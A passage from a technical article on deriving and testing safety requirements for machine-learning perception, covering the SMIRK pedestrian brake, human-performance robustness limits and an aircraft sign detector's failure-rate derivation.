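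The data requirements fall into four groups. The images must be relevant, for instance taken from the position of the car's camera. They must be complete, showing pedestrians at every distance from 10 to 100 metres and from every angle. The crossing study had asked only for a "sufficient range", which the SMIRK team replaced with specific ranges. The data must also be balanced by gender and age. The labels must be accurate. The box around a pedestrian has to contain the whole person and be no more than 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that would do so. Gauerhof and colleagues explain that a box that cuts off an arm could hide a position error of more than 50 cm, while a box that is too large marks free space as occupied.

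To meet these requirements, the team used all eight suitable human figures in the simulator's catalogue: four men, three women and a boy. Each figure walked or ran through 616 scenarios. The pedestrians were therefore 50% men, 37.5% women and 12.5% children, close to the shares in fatal pedestrian accidents in Sweden (57%, 31% and 12%), but with somewhat more women to limit gender bias. The team also simulated spheres, cubes, cones, pyramids and cylinders as objects for which the car should not brake.

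This balance holds only for the collection as a whole. The training data contained only two men and one woman, all in casual or business clothes. The team kept the child, a businesswoman and a male construction worker for the final verification. This made the verification a harder and more informative test, but it left the training data with no children or construction workers.

### Missed pedestrians against needless braking

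The developers choose how high the detector's confidence score must be for a pedestrian to count as detected. If they lower this threshold, the system misses fewer pedestrians but mistakes more objects for pedestrians. The SMIRK tests could not measure how often needless braking would cause a rear-end crash, because the operating conditions exclude other traffic.

Borg and colleagues set the threshold at 0.448, the value at which false detections in part of the development data met the 0.1% limit. That limit therefore determined how sensitive the detector would be, and the team then checked whether the detector still found enough pedestrians.

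In the developers' own tests on new data, within 80 metres, the detector alone made false detections in 0.42% of images, four times the limit. The safety cage adds a second network, an autoencoder, which compresses each image and then tries to reconstruct it. It reconstructs familiar images well and unfamiliar ones badly, so a large error suggests that the image does not resemble the training data. When the error is large, SMIRK does not brake and leaves control to the driver. With the cage, false detections fell to 0.012%, within the limit, while misses rose only from 173 to 193.

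The cage reduced performance much more in the final verification, which engineers from a different company led. The table shows the combined results for all pedestrians.

| Criterion | Limit | Detector alone | With safety cage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detections within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Misses within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
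| Five-image sequences with more than one miss | at most 1% in the requirement, 3% in the test results | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The detector alone exceeded the limit on false detections, which the team gave as a reason for having the cage. With the cage, false detections within 80 metres fell from 330 to 23, but misses rose from 210 to 2,972, or nine more misses for every false detection removed.

This ratio depends on the test data, in which 97% of the images contained a pedestrian. Within 80 metres, only about 5,900 images contained none. Even if only half of the 330 false detections came from those images, the detector without the cage was wrong on nearly 3% of them. The cage caused additional misses on about 1.8% of the images with pedestrians. If both kinds of image were equally common, the cage would remove more errors than it added. Whether it makes a car safer depends on how often the car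 meets pedestrians and other objects, and on how much harm each kind of error does. The team did not estimate either for real roads.

The requirement is for accuracy, but for the "detections" row the team divided the correct detections by all images, including those without a pedestrian, so even a perfect detector would have scored only 96.3%. Of the images with a pedestrian, the detector got 99.9% right on its own and 98.0% with the cage.

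Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK with its cage met all the requirements. For repeated misses, the requirement allows at most 1% of sequences to fail, but the test results use a limit of 3%, and the paper does not explain the difference. The observed rate of 2.3% meets only the looser limit. The cage makes repeated misses more likely because once it rejects an object, it keeps rejecting that object for the rest of the scenario.

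SMIRK easily met the remaining two criteria. The largest position error was 12.8 cm, and the slowest image took about 52 milliseconds to process, against a limit of 100.

### The construction worker

The safety cage increased misses unevenly across subgroups, with the construction worker, the only man in the verification data, accounting for 92% of the additional misses. Over all distances, the cage raised the number of misses from 54 to 2,600 for him, from 74 to 87 for the woman, and from 4,126 to 4,329 for the child.

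All the additional misses occurred within 50 metres, where the 7% limit applies. Borg and colleagues do not report the worker's miss rate within that range, but their other figures imply that it was between 8% and 9%. If the limit applied to each type of pedestrian separately, SMIRK would have failed it for the worker. SMIRK probably missed the worker more often because its autoencoder was trained on people in casual and business clothes and treated work clothes as unfamiliar. The requirement to reject anything unlike the training data then conflicted with the requirement to recognise people regardless of appearance.

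The team examined children separately, describing them as the most troublesome group, and found that the results for them met the limits. SMIRK missed 0.8% of images of the child within 50 metres. Beyond 80 metres it missed 24%, because a distant child covers very few pixels, but the team counted that distance as outside the operating conditions. They made no similar check for the worker, whose results appear only as part of the 3.2% average.

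People partly outside the picture were also hard to detect, and SMIRK with the cage missed 22% of them. The team recorded this in the log of known faulty behaviour that AMLAS requires and described it as an expected weakness of object detectors.

Adding workers to the training data would probably help, but the team would then need another unfamiliar figure for the verification.

Borg and colleagues also switched off the cage's autoencoder for objects less than 10 metres away, because it could not reliably tell people from cylinders at close range. This does not help a worker whom the cage has already rejected from farther away, because that rejection still stands when the car gets close.

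### Does the car stop?

Errors in single images do not correspond directly to accidents. The team counts a detection as correct only if the area shared by the predicted and true boxes is at least half of the total area they cover together. If the detector finds a distant child but draws the box badly, this counts as a false detection, even though braking would be right. A miss in one image may also be harmless if the detector finds the pedestrian a tenth of a second later.

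The team also tested the whole SMIRK system in simulated drives. Six characteristics, such as the pedestrian's speed and crossing angle, gave 2,430 possible combinations. The team reduced these to 25 scenarios that together covered every pair of values at least once. SMIRK started braking at the first opportunity in all 25, but the car still hit the pedestrian in two of them. In one, a pedestrian ran towards the car from 20 metres away, and the car hit her at almost its full speed of 16 metres per second (58 km/h). In the other, braking slowed the car from 11 to about 3 metres per second before impact.

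Both runs counted as passes because the criterion was that SMIRK starts to brake. Both would have failed under the no-contact criterion that NHTSA uses for real cars. The SMIRK criterion is reasonable for judging the detector, since the collisions were physically unavoidable, but it is a weaker measure of whether the car is safe.

The team also ran 13 scenarios with basic shapes, then repeated them with slightly altered values. SMIRK never braked for a shape. Even if these 26 runs were independent, the true rate of needless braking could still be as high as about 11%, by the rule of three.

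### From the simulator to real streets

SMIRK shows that a team can connect a hazard to a numerical threshold and a test result, and publish every step for others to check. Readers can see the problem with the construction worker only because the team published its results by subgroup. But the results are limited evidence of how a similar brake would perform on a real road.

The evidence is weakest on false alarms. The simulator contains only objects the team added, so the tests cannot show how SMIRK would react to others, such as a dog, a dustbin or a pedestrian on a poster. Borg and colleagues acknowledge that their non-pedestrian examples varied little, and that nobody yet knows how to write data requirements for such examples in a simulator. They also gave all pedestrians one radar signature and all non-pedestrian shapes another, which may have affected the system tests.

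Gauerhof and colleagues tested a detector on real street images and got much worse results. Its miss rate, averaged over a range of false-alarm rates, was 29% overall and 47% for the smallest figures. These results are not directly comparable with SMIRK's, because both the measure and the detector differ, but they show that the simulated task was much easier. The public dataset they used also failed to meet many of their data requirements. It contained no British crossings, no fog, no running pedestrians and no people with disabilities, and most of the pedestrians were much closer than 50 metres.

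SMIRK's detector is also old, and a newer one would probably make fewer mistakes, but it would not have solved the problem with the worker, whom the detector recognised almost every time before the safety cage rejected him. Detector errors also remain a problem in newer work. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) notes that detectors such as YOLO come with no specified limit on their errors, which can grow in rain and fog. It proposes using a stated bound on these errors to correct the detector's output, so that the vehicle's controller stays within safe limits. Feifel, in a doctoral thesis defended in December 2025, still describes camera-based pedestrian detection with neural networks as a challenging milestone for automated driving.

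### Later safety cases

Other teams have since applied AMLAS outside the car industry. Paterson and colleagues describe a wildfire alarm that uses satellite images, whose developers, like SMIRK's, had to balance missed emergencies against false alarms. For a system that recommends drug and fluid doses for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, clinicians, developers and safety engineers had to work out together which treatments would count as unsafe. In a system for diagnosing prostate cancer, one hazard emerged only after deployment. The system could correctly report cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue, and a criterion based only on correct diagnoses would not detect this error.

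Researchers have also extended the method to other kinds of AI. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts it to models that learn by trial and error instead of from labelled examples. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025) applies similar argument patterns to an object detector in automated valet parking, and formalises them so that developers can calculate how much confidence the evidence supports. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026), which cites SMIRK, covers driving systems whose model turns images and language into driving actions. These systems may lack a separate pedestrian detector for which engineers could set a maximum miss rate.

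Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, describe a wider problem with traditional safety cases, which are based on the assumption that engineers specify what a system does and that it then stays the same until the next approved change. Developers of recent general-purpose AI discover many of its abilities only after training, and a supplier may update a model without the knowledge of the company that uses it. Lee and colleagues therefore want developers to update the safety case continually as new test results arrive. They include a reusable argument for accepting a risk that stays below a threshold, but someone still has to choose the threshold. Four years after the AMLAS guidance appeared, Paterson and colleagues still list how to define precise safety metrics for machine learning as an open question.

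## Image robustness limits measured on human viewers

SMIRK drives only on clear days with clean sensors. Other systems have to cope with frost, glare and blur, so their requirements must state how much of each they should tolerate. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) sets these limits by testing human viewers instead of asking them. The team, from the universities of Toronto and Waterloo in Canada, started from the principle that an image change that does not affect a person's decision should not affect the system's either.

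### Choosing the image changes

The team first needed changes that could cause danger in real use, and looked for them in CV-HAZOP, a public checklist of things that can go wrong in computer vision. HAZOP, short for hazard and operability analysis, comes from the chemical industry. *CV-HAZOP* describes how Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues adapted the method at the AIT Austrian Institute of Technology. They treated vision as information flowing from light sources, through the air and off objects, to a camera and then an algorithm. Each location has parameters, such as the transparency of the air.

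The analysts combined every parameter with guide words such as "no", "less" and "faster", and asked what each combination could mean. "No" might mean a surface that reflects no light, and "faster" an object that moves more quickly than expected. The 52 parameters and 17 guide words gave 884 combinations, some with several meanings, and the analysts ended up with 947 entries. According to Zendel, Murschitz and Humenberger, the work took nine experts a year.

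Hu and colleagues started with a list of 1,470 entries and dropped those about the algorithm, the number of cameras or timing, which left 954. Of the 50 image changes available in two software libraries, 45 matched an entry on the list, and 31 of those 45 could vary continuously in strength. The team chose eight that each matched a different entry: frost, brightness, contrast, defocus blur, random noise, JPEG compression and two kinds of colour change.

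The checklist therefore only filtered changes that software could already produce. None of the final eight changes resembles one object partly hiding another, although that hazard is on the checklist.

### How much has the picture changed?

The libraries have a strength setting for each change, but the same setting can have opposite effects on different photographs. Brightening makes a car easier to see in a dark photograph but can make it disappear in a pale one. The team therefore measured each change's effect on the picture, using a score called visual change (Δᵥ).

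The score uses visual information fidelity (VIF), an established estimate of how good an altered image looks compared with the original. A VIF of 1 means equal quality, and a higher value means that the change improved the image. A second measure checks whether people could notice the change at all. The definition is:

- Δᵥ = 0 if the change is invisible or improves the image.
- Δᵥ = 1 − VIF otherwise.

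The team tested how much change people tolerate in an experiment with about 2,000 participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. Each participant saw a picture for 200 milliseconds, followed by visual noise, and had to choose "car" or "not car". Nobody saw two versions of the same picture. For each change, five people judged each of 1,000 altered pictures and their originals, which gave 80,000 answers.

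The researchers sorted the altered pictures by Δᵥ, divided them into intervals and smoothed the results. They set one limit where people's accuracy fell significantly below their accuracy on the originals. They set a second where people's answers matched those for the original pictures less well than they did under the mildest changes.

| Image change | Limit for accuracy | Limit for unchanged answers |
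|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Gaussian (random) noise | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| RGB (colour shift) | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 |
| Colour jitter | 0.48 | 0.48 |

The limits vary so much that Δᵥ alone is a poor guide to whether people can recognise what is in a picture. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026) similarly warns that a better-looking image does not necessarily lead to better recognition by models. Each kind of change and each kind of picture needs its own experiment. The accuracy limit for frost was only 0.61 on the tiny, blurry images of another dataset, CIFAR-10.

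The limits also depend on the size of the experiment. If people recognise 95% of the originals and an interval contains 250 answers, their accuracy has to fall below about 93% for the drop to be significant on a standard test. Smaller drops would be significant in a larger experiment, which could produce lower limits that would be easier for a machine to meet.

Hu and colleagues checked whether the limits were stable by repeating the analysis on two random subsets, each with 60% of the pictures, and got similar curves. This is only mildly reassuring because they compared the subsets with the full data that contained them. The paper's brightness limits are also inconsistent. They are 0.8 and 0.86 in the text, but both are 0.87 in the table.

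### Two requirements, worked for frost

The first requirement, correctness-preservation, is that the system's accuracy must not drop when images are changed within the human limit. To check this for frost, a tester adds frost of random strength to a set of pictures, keeps those with Δᵥ up to 0.84, and compares the system's accuracy on them with its accuracy on the originals. ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, classified 99.57% of the originals and 99.07% of the frosted pictures correctly, so it missed the requirement by half a percentage point.

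The second requirement, prediction-preservation, is that the system keeps giving the same answer. Here the tester allows frost up to 0.91. The target is the share of answers the system keeps under the mildest frost, because even tiny changes can alter a few answers. ResNet50 kept 99.11% of its answers, against a target of 99.2%. This check needs no correct labels, so a developer can run it on unlabelled recordings.

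People's accuracy fell at 0.84, while their answers stayed stable up to 0.91. The two results are compatible because the second comparison starts from a lower baseline. Different people judged the original and the altered picture, and they did not always agree even when the change was tiny.

The team automated the check with software that draws many batches of pictures (200 batches of 50 in the paper's example), alters them, and calculates the average shortfall Δ and its standard deviation σ. A system passes with 95% confidence if Δ + 1.645σ ≤ 0.

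None of the 13 models passed either requirement at this confidence level. Hu and colleagues did not find this surprising, because nobody had trained the models on pictures covering the full range that people tolerate. But the test was also very hard to pass. For ResNet50 and random noise, the accuracy shortfall was 0.45 percentage points and σ was 0.61. To pass with the same σ, a model would have to be one percentage point more accurate on noisy pictures than on clean ones. ResNet50 got 99.5% of the clean ones right, so it had no room for that much improvement.

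On ordinary photographs, the models' accuracy fell short by only 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points, and several models kept their answers slightly more often than the target required. On CIFAR-10, the accuracy shortfalls were between 0.8 and 8 points.

The check also revealed weaknesses that the standard benchmarks of the time, ImageNet-C and CIFAR-10-C, had missed. Those benchmarks apply each change at five preset strengths, which often leaves out part of the range that people tolerate. One CIFAR-10 model came second of seven for accuracy on compressed images, both on the benchmark and under the new check, but last for keeping its answers unchanged. Some other differences in ranking are too small to matter. On ordinary photographs with noise, for example, the best and worst models differed by about a tenth of a percentage point in how well they kept their answers relative to the target.

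### From "is it a car?" to "where is it?"

An emergency braking system must locate pedestrians, but the 2022 experiment tested only whether a picture showed a car. The group had already tried the general idea on an object detector in *Towards Requirements Specification for Machine-learned Perception Based on Human Performance* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2020). *DecompoVision* (Hu, Marsso and colleagues, 2023) then extended the 2022 method by splitting detection into two steps, finding an object and naming it.

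The precision of the whole task is the product of the precision of its two steps. If 90% of a detector's boxes are in the right place and it names 80% of those correctly, its overall precision is 72%. If neither figure falls when frost appears, their product cannot fall, so a system that meets both requirements also meets the combined one. A system can meet the combined requirement without meeting both, because a gain in one step can offset a loss in the other. The project's supplement, *Reliability Requirements*, explains that the limit for the whole task is the lowest of the limits for its steps.

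Splitting the task can also help developers choose between models. Two detectors had the same overall score of 0.39 for detecting people. On a scale from 0 to 1 for how well each requirement was met, one scored 0.77 for locating people and 0.84 for labeling them. The other scored 0.81 and 0.73, so it might suit a brake that depends more on position.

The abstract in the programme of ESEC/FSE (2023), a software engineering conference, reports new weaknesses among 13 widely used detectors. But the work's testing on human viewers is narrower than in the 2022 study, since the page *Human Experiment* lists only two image changes, frost and brightness.

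### Is human vision the right limit?

This principle lets developers set a limit without first agreeing on an acceptable accident rate. Collecting the human data also requires only 1,000 seconds of viewing time for each image change. But the limit is based on where people start to make more mistakes, and nobody has calculated how many collisions a system that just meets it would cause.

A useless system can still meet the accuracy requirement. In an example from Hu and colleagues, ResNet50 passes although it classifies only a third of the pictures correctly both before and after a change in brightness. The requirement also averages over all strengths of frost, so very good results in light frost can offset bad ones in heavy frost. A developer would need to set a separate minimum for accuracy and look at results for the worst conditions on their own.

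Railway researchers have tried to link perception more directly to harm. *Mainline Automatic Train Horn and Brake Performance Metric* (Tagiew, 2023) proposes a measure of obstacle detection that should help predict how many accidents a given system would have under given operating conditions. *Measuring Train Driver Performance as Key to Approval of Driverless Trains* (Tagiew, 2025) uses train drivers in a simulator to provide the human benchmark.

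The Canadian participants, by contrast, were members of the public looking at still pictures. British law compares self-driving vehicles with careful and competent drivers. For medical scans, the participants would have to be radiologists, because an untrained person may not find a tumour even in a perfect image. The 200-millisecond limit was meant to make the comparison with a machine fair, but a driver who is unsure can look for longer. The experiment may therefore underestimate what an attentive driver can see, and the resulting requirement may be too lenient.

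In some uses even expert human sight is not good enough. The Association for Advancing Automation's *The Case for Machine Vision vs. Human Vision* gives the example of computer chips, whose critical defects become harder for inspectors to see as the circuits shrink. Similarly, if people cannot see a pedestrian in the dark, a robustness limit measured on human viewers does not require the car to detect the pedestrian, although an automatic brake could help most in that situation.

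Hu and colleagues answer that human performance is a minimum. They also consider the opposite worry, that it is too hard for machines to match, and suggest that training on suitably altered pictures might help. Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024) tested this in a larger experiment with 7,718 participants, 14 image changes and 16 categories of object, reported in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*.

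The researchers plotted human and model accuracy as Δᵥ rises from 0 to 1. To get their main score, they divided the area by which the model's curve falls below the human curve by the total area under the human curve, then subtracted the result from 1. A model that is never less accurate than people scores 1. Retraining an ordinary ResNet50 on altered pictures raised its score for one type of blur from 0.57 to 0.77. None of the models they studied matched human accuracy over the whole range, but for random noise the best three were more accurate than people once Δᵥ exceeded 0.85.

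Newer models can outperform people on some distorted images. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) introduced six artificial distortions, such as rebuilding a picture from small tiles of other pictures, because models trained on images from the web have already seen ordinary blur and noise. The study tested 19 people in a laboratory, giving them 2.5 seconds per picture. The best models roughly equalled the best person on three of the distortions and clearly did better on the other three. A requirement based on human limits would therefore be lower than what these models can already achieve in some conditions.

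Models that match people's accuracy can still make different mistakes. Li and colleagues used a version of Cohen's kappa to measure how far people and models erred on the same pictures, and found values between 0 and 0.4. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) found that one person's mistakes on distorted images predict another person's answers better than any model's mistakes do. However, *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) shows that comparisons on a single distortion can be quite uncertain. The mismatch extends beyond distorted pictures. In *More Accurate, Less Human*, Athreya (2026) compared 45 models with people on tasks such as recognising silhouettes and grouping marks by colour, and several commercial models resembled people much less than their accuracy would suggest.

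These differences matter because people cannot always anticipate which changes will cause a machine to make mistakes. In the experiment by Shen and colleagues, four kinds of random noise affected people in much the same way, but when the noise was heavy, models performed better with one kind than with another. A developer can reuse the human limit for similar kinds of noise but still has to test the model on each. A test of image changes would not have revealed SMIRK's problem with the construction worker, whose pictures were clear.

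Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, took four classifiers trained to resist tiny, malicious image changes and generated 1,008 pictures on which pairs of them disagreed. Sixty people then chose between the two classifiers' answers. Each classifier matched people's choices about half the time, but the average had to be 50% because every choice agreed with exactly one of the two classifiers.

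The stronger evidence comes from 17 other robust models that played no part in making the pictures. Their classifications matched those of individual people 67.3% of the time, while people's classifications matched each other's 81.3% of the time. Reznik and colleagues chose the pictures to make classifiers disagree, so these rates do not measure how often such disagreements occur in ordinary use.

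## An aircraft emergency brake: from failure rates to model performance

Hu and colleagues could set a limit for frost without knowing how many accidents a system within that limit would cause. Aviation engineers instead start by deciding how often a failure may happen, then divide that allowance among the aircraft's systems and parts. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) extends this division to a neural network that looks for signs on the ground, and calculates the share of images in which the network may miss a sign.

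### Severity classes and their probabilities

For each function of an aircraft, engineers list the ways it can fail and rate each one by its worst credible effect. Every severity class has a maximum average probability. *Advances in UAV Avionics Systems Architecture, Classification and Integration* (2025) gives these figures:

| Class | Worst credible effect | Maximum probability per flight hour |
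|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | An accident with several deaths | 1 in a billion (10⁻⁹) |
| Hazardous | A serious incident with some injuries or deaths | 1 in 10 million (10⁻⁷) |
| Major | Difficulties, but the aircraft can still fly and land safely | 1 in 100,000 (10⁻⁵) |
| Minor | A problem that the crew or the system can deal with | 1 in 1,000 (10⁻³) |

Testing alone cannot confirm a limit of one failure in a billion hours, so engineers calculate the probability of failure with a fault tree. This diagram traces an unwanted event back to the combinations of smaller failures that could cause it. Engineers know from experience how often a pump or a sensor breaks, and they add or multiply these rates according to the diagram.

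In conventional practice, only hardware gets such numbers, as in the car standard ISO 26262. Software developers must instead follow a process of reviews and tests, which is stricter when a failure would be more severe. The "development assurance levels" for this process run from A, for software whose failure could be catastrophic, to D, for minor effects, and E, for no effect on safety.

A neural network is software too, but it can give wrong answers even when its developers have followed the process perfectly. Pai therefore gives the network a failure probability in the fault tree, as if it were hardware, and acknowledges that this departs from normal practice.

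### A camera that looks for "no entry" signs

The system helps pilots while they taxi. A camera on the aircraft films the ground ahead, and a network detects the "no entry" signs that mark restricted areas of an airport. When the system confirms a sign, it alerts the crew. It can also brake by itself, but Pai derives requirements only for the alert. The design comes from *Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System* (Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues, 2024).

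An alert requires more than one detection. A simple rule collects the network's outputs for 12 successive images and confirms a sign if enough of them are detections, in any order.

The number 12 depends on how far the aircraft travels before it can stop. It taxis at up to 30 knots (15.4 metres per second), and the network must start detecting signs from 85 metres away. If the pilot takes three seconds to react, the aircraft travels 46 metres in that time and another 20 while braking. That leaves about 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, enough for 12 images at roughly ten per second.

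Dmitriev and colleagues rated a failure of the alert as minor, because pilots are supposed to see the signs themselves and the alert only protects a distracted crew. The limit is therefore one failure per 1,000 flight hours. If pilots came to rely on the alert, or if the derivation covered automatic braking, the failure might have to be rated as more severe.

On a four-hour flight, that limit allows a probability of four in 1,000. The fault tree allots a tenth of this, four in 10,000, to missed signs. An average flight passes two signs, which halves the allowance to two in 10,000, or one in 5,000. Pai describes this as a limit per taxi operation, though the halving makes sense only if the limit applies to each sign.

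Pai also corrects the earlier fault tree, which counted a missing alert as a breakdown of the alerting system. The network can miss a sign while all the equipment is working normally, so the two failures need separate entries.

### From one missed sign in 5,000 to one missed image in ten

A trained network always gives the same answer to the same image, so it may seem odd to give it a failure probability. The chance comes from which images the aircraft happens to meet:

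P(wrong answer) = Σₓ w(x) · P(x)

Here w(x) is 1 if the network gets image x wrong and 0 if it gets it right, and P(x) is how often that image occurs. The probability of error therefore depends on both the network and its surroundings. If fog makes the network miss more signs, that probability will be higher at a foggy airport.

Pai then treats the 12 images as 12 independent trials, each with the same probability p of a miss. If k misses are enough to prevent confirmation, the binomial formula gives the chance that the system fails to confirm a sign:

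P(sign not confirmed) = Σ C(12, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to 12

C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. If the rule requires six detections, seven misses prevent confirmation, so k = 7. With p = 0.1, the first term is 792 × 0.1⁷ × 0.9⁵, or about 4.7 in 100,000, and the remaining terms bring the total to 5 in 100,000. The system would miss one sign in 20,000, a quarter of the limit of one in 5,000. It would reach that limit at p = 0.124.

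From this calculation Pai writes requirements at several levels:

- The whole component must fail to confirm fewer than two signs in 10,000.
- It must confirm a sign whenever at least six of the 12 images contain a detection.
- The network must miss the sign in at most 10% of test images, which is the same as a recall of at least 90%.
- Its true miss rate in service must be at most 12.4%. Nobody can measure this rate exactly, so the lower test limit leaves a margin.

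A further requirement limits the "miss ratio", the share of misses in a sequence of 12, to 18.7%, which means at most two misses. Pai gets this figure by adding one standard deviation to the average number of misses. But a network with the permitted miss rate of 10% would have three or more misses in about 11% of sequences, so the figure can't serve as a limit on every sequence.

The network must be much better if the rule requires more detections. By the same formula, it could miss about 17% of images if the rule required five detections, but only about 8% if it required seven. Dmitriev and colleagues chose five and, using a different approximation, permitted a miss rate of 19%. With those values, the binomial formula gives about four missed signs in 10,000, which is twice the limit.

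Requiring fewer detections also makes false alerts more likely. Pai leaves these for later work and concedes that the requirements are too optimistic without them. Suppose the network wrongly reports a sign in 10% of the images that contain none, again independently. Requiring six detections would then confirm a sign that isn't there in about one sequence in 1,850, and requiring five would do so in about one in 230. An aircraft that taxis for 20 minutes passes through about 1,000 separate sequences, so even the stricter rule would produce a false alert on roughly every second flight, while the limit for the whole alert is one malfunction in 1,000 flight hours.

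### Twelve images of the same sign

The 12 images are about a tenth of a second apart and show the same sign in the same light. If low sun hides the sign in one image, it will probably hide it in the next. Pai accepts that the binomial model wrongly assumes the images are independent.

This greatly affects the result. Suppose a network finds every sign in every image, except the 1% of signs that are dirty or badly lit, which it always misses. Its miss rate per image is 1%, a tenth of what the requirement allows, but the system misses one sign in 100, which is 50 times the limit.

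Pai defends the assumption by arguing that it is used only to set the requirements. When developers verify the finished component, they must use realistic sequences of similar images and check every requirement, including the limit on missed signs. Separating the two steps is reasonable, but it means that a recall of 90% does not show that the component is safe.

Pai makes a second, weaker argument that random errors lie between perfect behaviour and constant failure, so requirements derived from random errors represent the tolerable worst case. But for the same average miss rate, errors concentrated on a few signs can be worse than random ones, as the dirty signs example shows.

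The assumption also makes strict targets look easy to reach. If engineers rated the failure as major, the limit would be 100 times stricter, or one missed sign in 500,000. According to the binomial formula, the network could meet it by reducing its miss rate from 12.4% to about 6%. Safety engineers should need good evidence that the errors are unrelated before they believe that halving the errors on single images makes the whole system 100 times safer.

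*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) suggests splitting the test data by shared causes of failure, such as low sun, and estimating the failure probability separately for each. Statistical models for dependent failures are another option, but their parameters are hard to estimate when failures are rare.

### What testing could confirm

Pai did not train or test a network, but did calculate how much test data the network's miss rate would need. The formula comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which holds whatever the distribution of the data:

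n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

Here ε is the largest acceptable gap between the measured and the true miss rate, and δ is the accepted chance of a larger gap. Pai sets ε at 0.012, half the margin between 10% and 12.4%, and δ at one in 1,000. These values require 26,393 independent samples. Pai points out that this number is pessimistic. The usual normal approximation would give about 6,800.

Images of the same approach to a sign are not independent, so the 26,393 samples would have to come from about that many separate approaches. With that many approaches, developers could count the missed signs directly. If the system missed at most one, they would have shown with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than one sign in 5,000. By the rule of three, 15,000 approaches without a miss would show the same. Such a count is better evidence than the miss rate per image because it already includes the effect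 of similar images.

The approaches would still have to represent the airports, weather and light that the aircraft will meet, and the result would no longer hold if airports introduced signs with a different design.

Robustness remains largely unresolved. Pai attributes failures on blurred or abnormal images to an incomplete description of the operating conditions, and proposes splitting the permitted error between these failures and ordinary mistakes. But the derivation gives no figure for either part, and it assumes the camera is clean enough to record the scene faithfully.

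### A failure probability or an average

Safety engineers need to know how often each dangerous failure will happen per flight hour, but machine-learning developers can usually offer an average accuracy on a test set. A good average can hide errors that occur mostly on signs at dusk, just as SMIRK's average hid its problem with the construction worker. The test set may also contain more or fewer difficult cases than real airports do.

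Scale is another difficulty. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) compares the failure rates that industries demand with what image tests can show. In its example, a classifier that fails once in 100 million images would still fail ten times too often for a car allowed only one failure in a billion.

Even the American and European bodies jointly writing a standard for machine learning in aviation describe learned components in two ways. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by SAE International and EUROCAE, treats a deployed model as software, which is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. It also equates safety in machine learning with performance at thresholds and the acceptance of some error. A model that misses 10% of images is wrong under the first description but may be good enough under the second.

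### What the European regulator asks of applicants

*Concept Paper: Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications* (2024) sets out what the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) expects from companies seeking its approval. Level 1 systems assist people, and Level 2 systems work alongside people who supervise them. EASA's general principle is that an AI system should pose no more risk than an equivalent conventional one.

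EASA wants applicants to list the ways the learned component can fail and choose performance measures that reflect its reliability. Where the safety assessment needs numbers, the measures must give a conservative estimate of how likely each kind of failure is. Because a model usually does worse on new data than on its training data, applicants must also add a margin for the difference. They then work out how later processing, such as a rule requiring six detections out of 12, changes the result. They must also find and deal with any part of the operating conditions where errors are concentrated.

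The agency warns applicants that the errors they measure are averages, and acknowledges in a footnote that connecting probability in machine learning with safety analysis is challenging and needs more research. Pai adds that the guidance doesn't explain how to derive a requirement on the model from a safety target. The sign-detector derivation tries to fill that gap.

EASA will initially accept learned components only at assurance level C or lower, which rules out those whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic. The joint standard from SAE International and EUROCAE sets the same limit for aircraft systems. Its first edition also covers only models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service, and it leaves out information security and human factors.

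### Who had a say, and where the rules stand

The joint committee has worked since 2019, with members from industry, universities and the authorities. Its first ballot at SAE, which ended in April 2025, produced about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) then invited non-members to comment on the draft.

In August 2025 SAE International and EUROCAE aimed to publish the standard in June 2026, but they missed that date. EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, still lists it as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. Worked examples and supporting information are due in mid-2027. *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025) predicts that regulators will recognise the standard as a way of complying with the future European rules.

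Those rules are also unfinished. In November 2025 EASA published its first regulatory proposal on AI, NPA 2025-07, in response to the EU's AI Act. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, comments closed in March 2026 and the agency still had not published its responses in September. A second proposal will apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. EASA (2026) also invited comments until 12 August on a third issue of the concept paper, which adds more highly automated operations and systems that learn by trial and error.

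EASA has also surveyed aviation professionals. *Ethics for AI in Aviation* (Berlenga, 2025) reports their views on eight imagined uses of AI, including support for pilots who have to abandon a landing. Two thirds of the respondents rejected at least one use, for reasons that included the systems' performance and poorly defined operating conditions. Respondents strongly favoured regulation in all eight cases. These answers help a regulator decide what to cover, but they don't show how many missed signs a pilot would tolerate.

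The agency planned a survey of the general public for 2026, with autonomous taxiing as one of the scenarios. Money.ro's *Putem avea încredere în zborurile de pasageri asistate de inteligența artificială?* reports that the survey's results will not decide whether a system gets approval.

### Ways to ask less of the network

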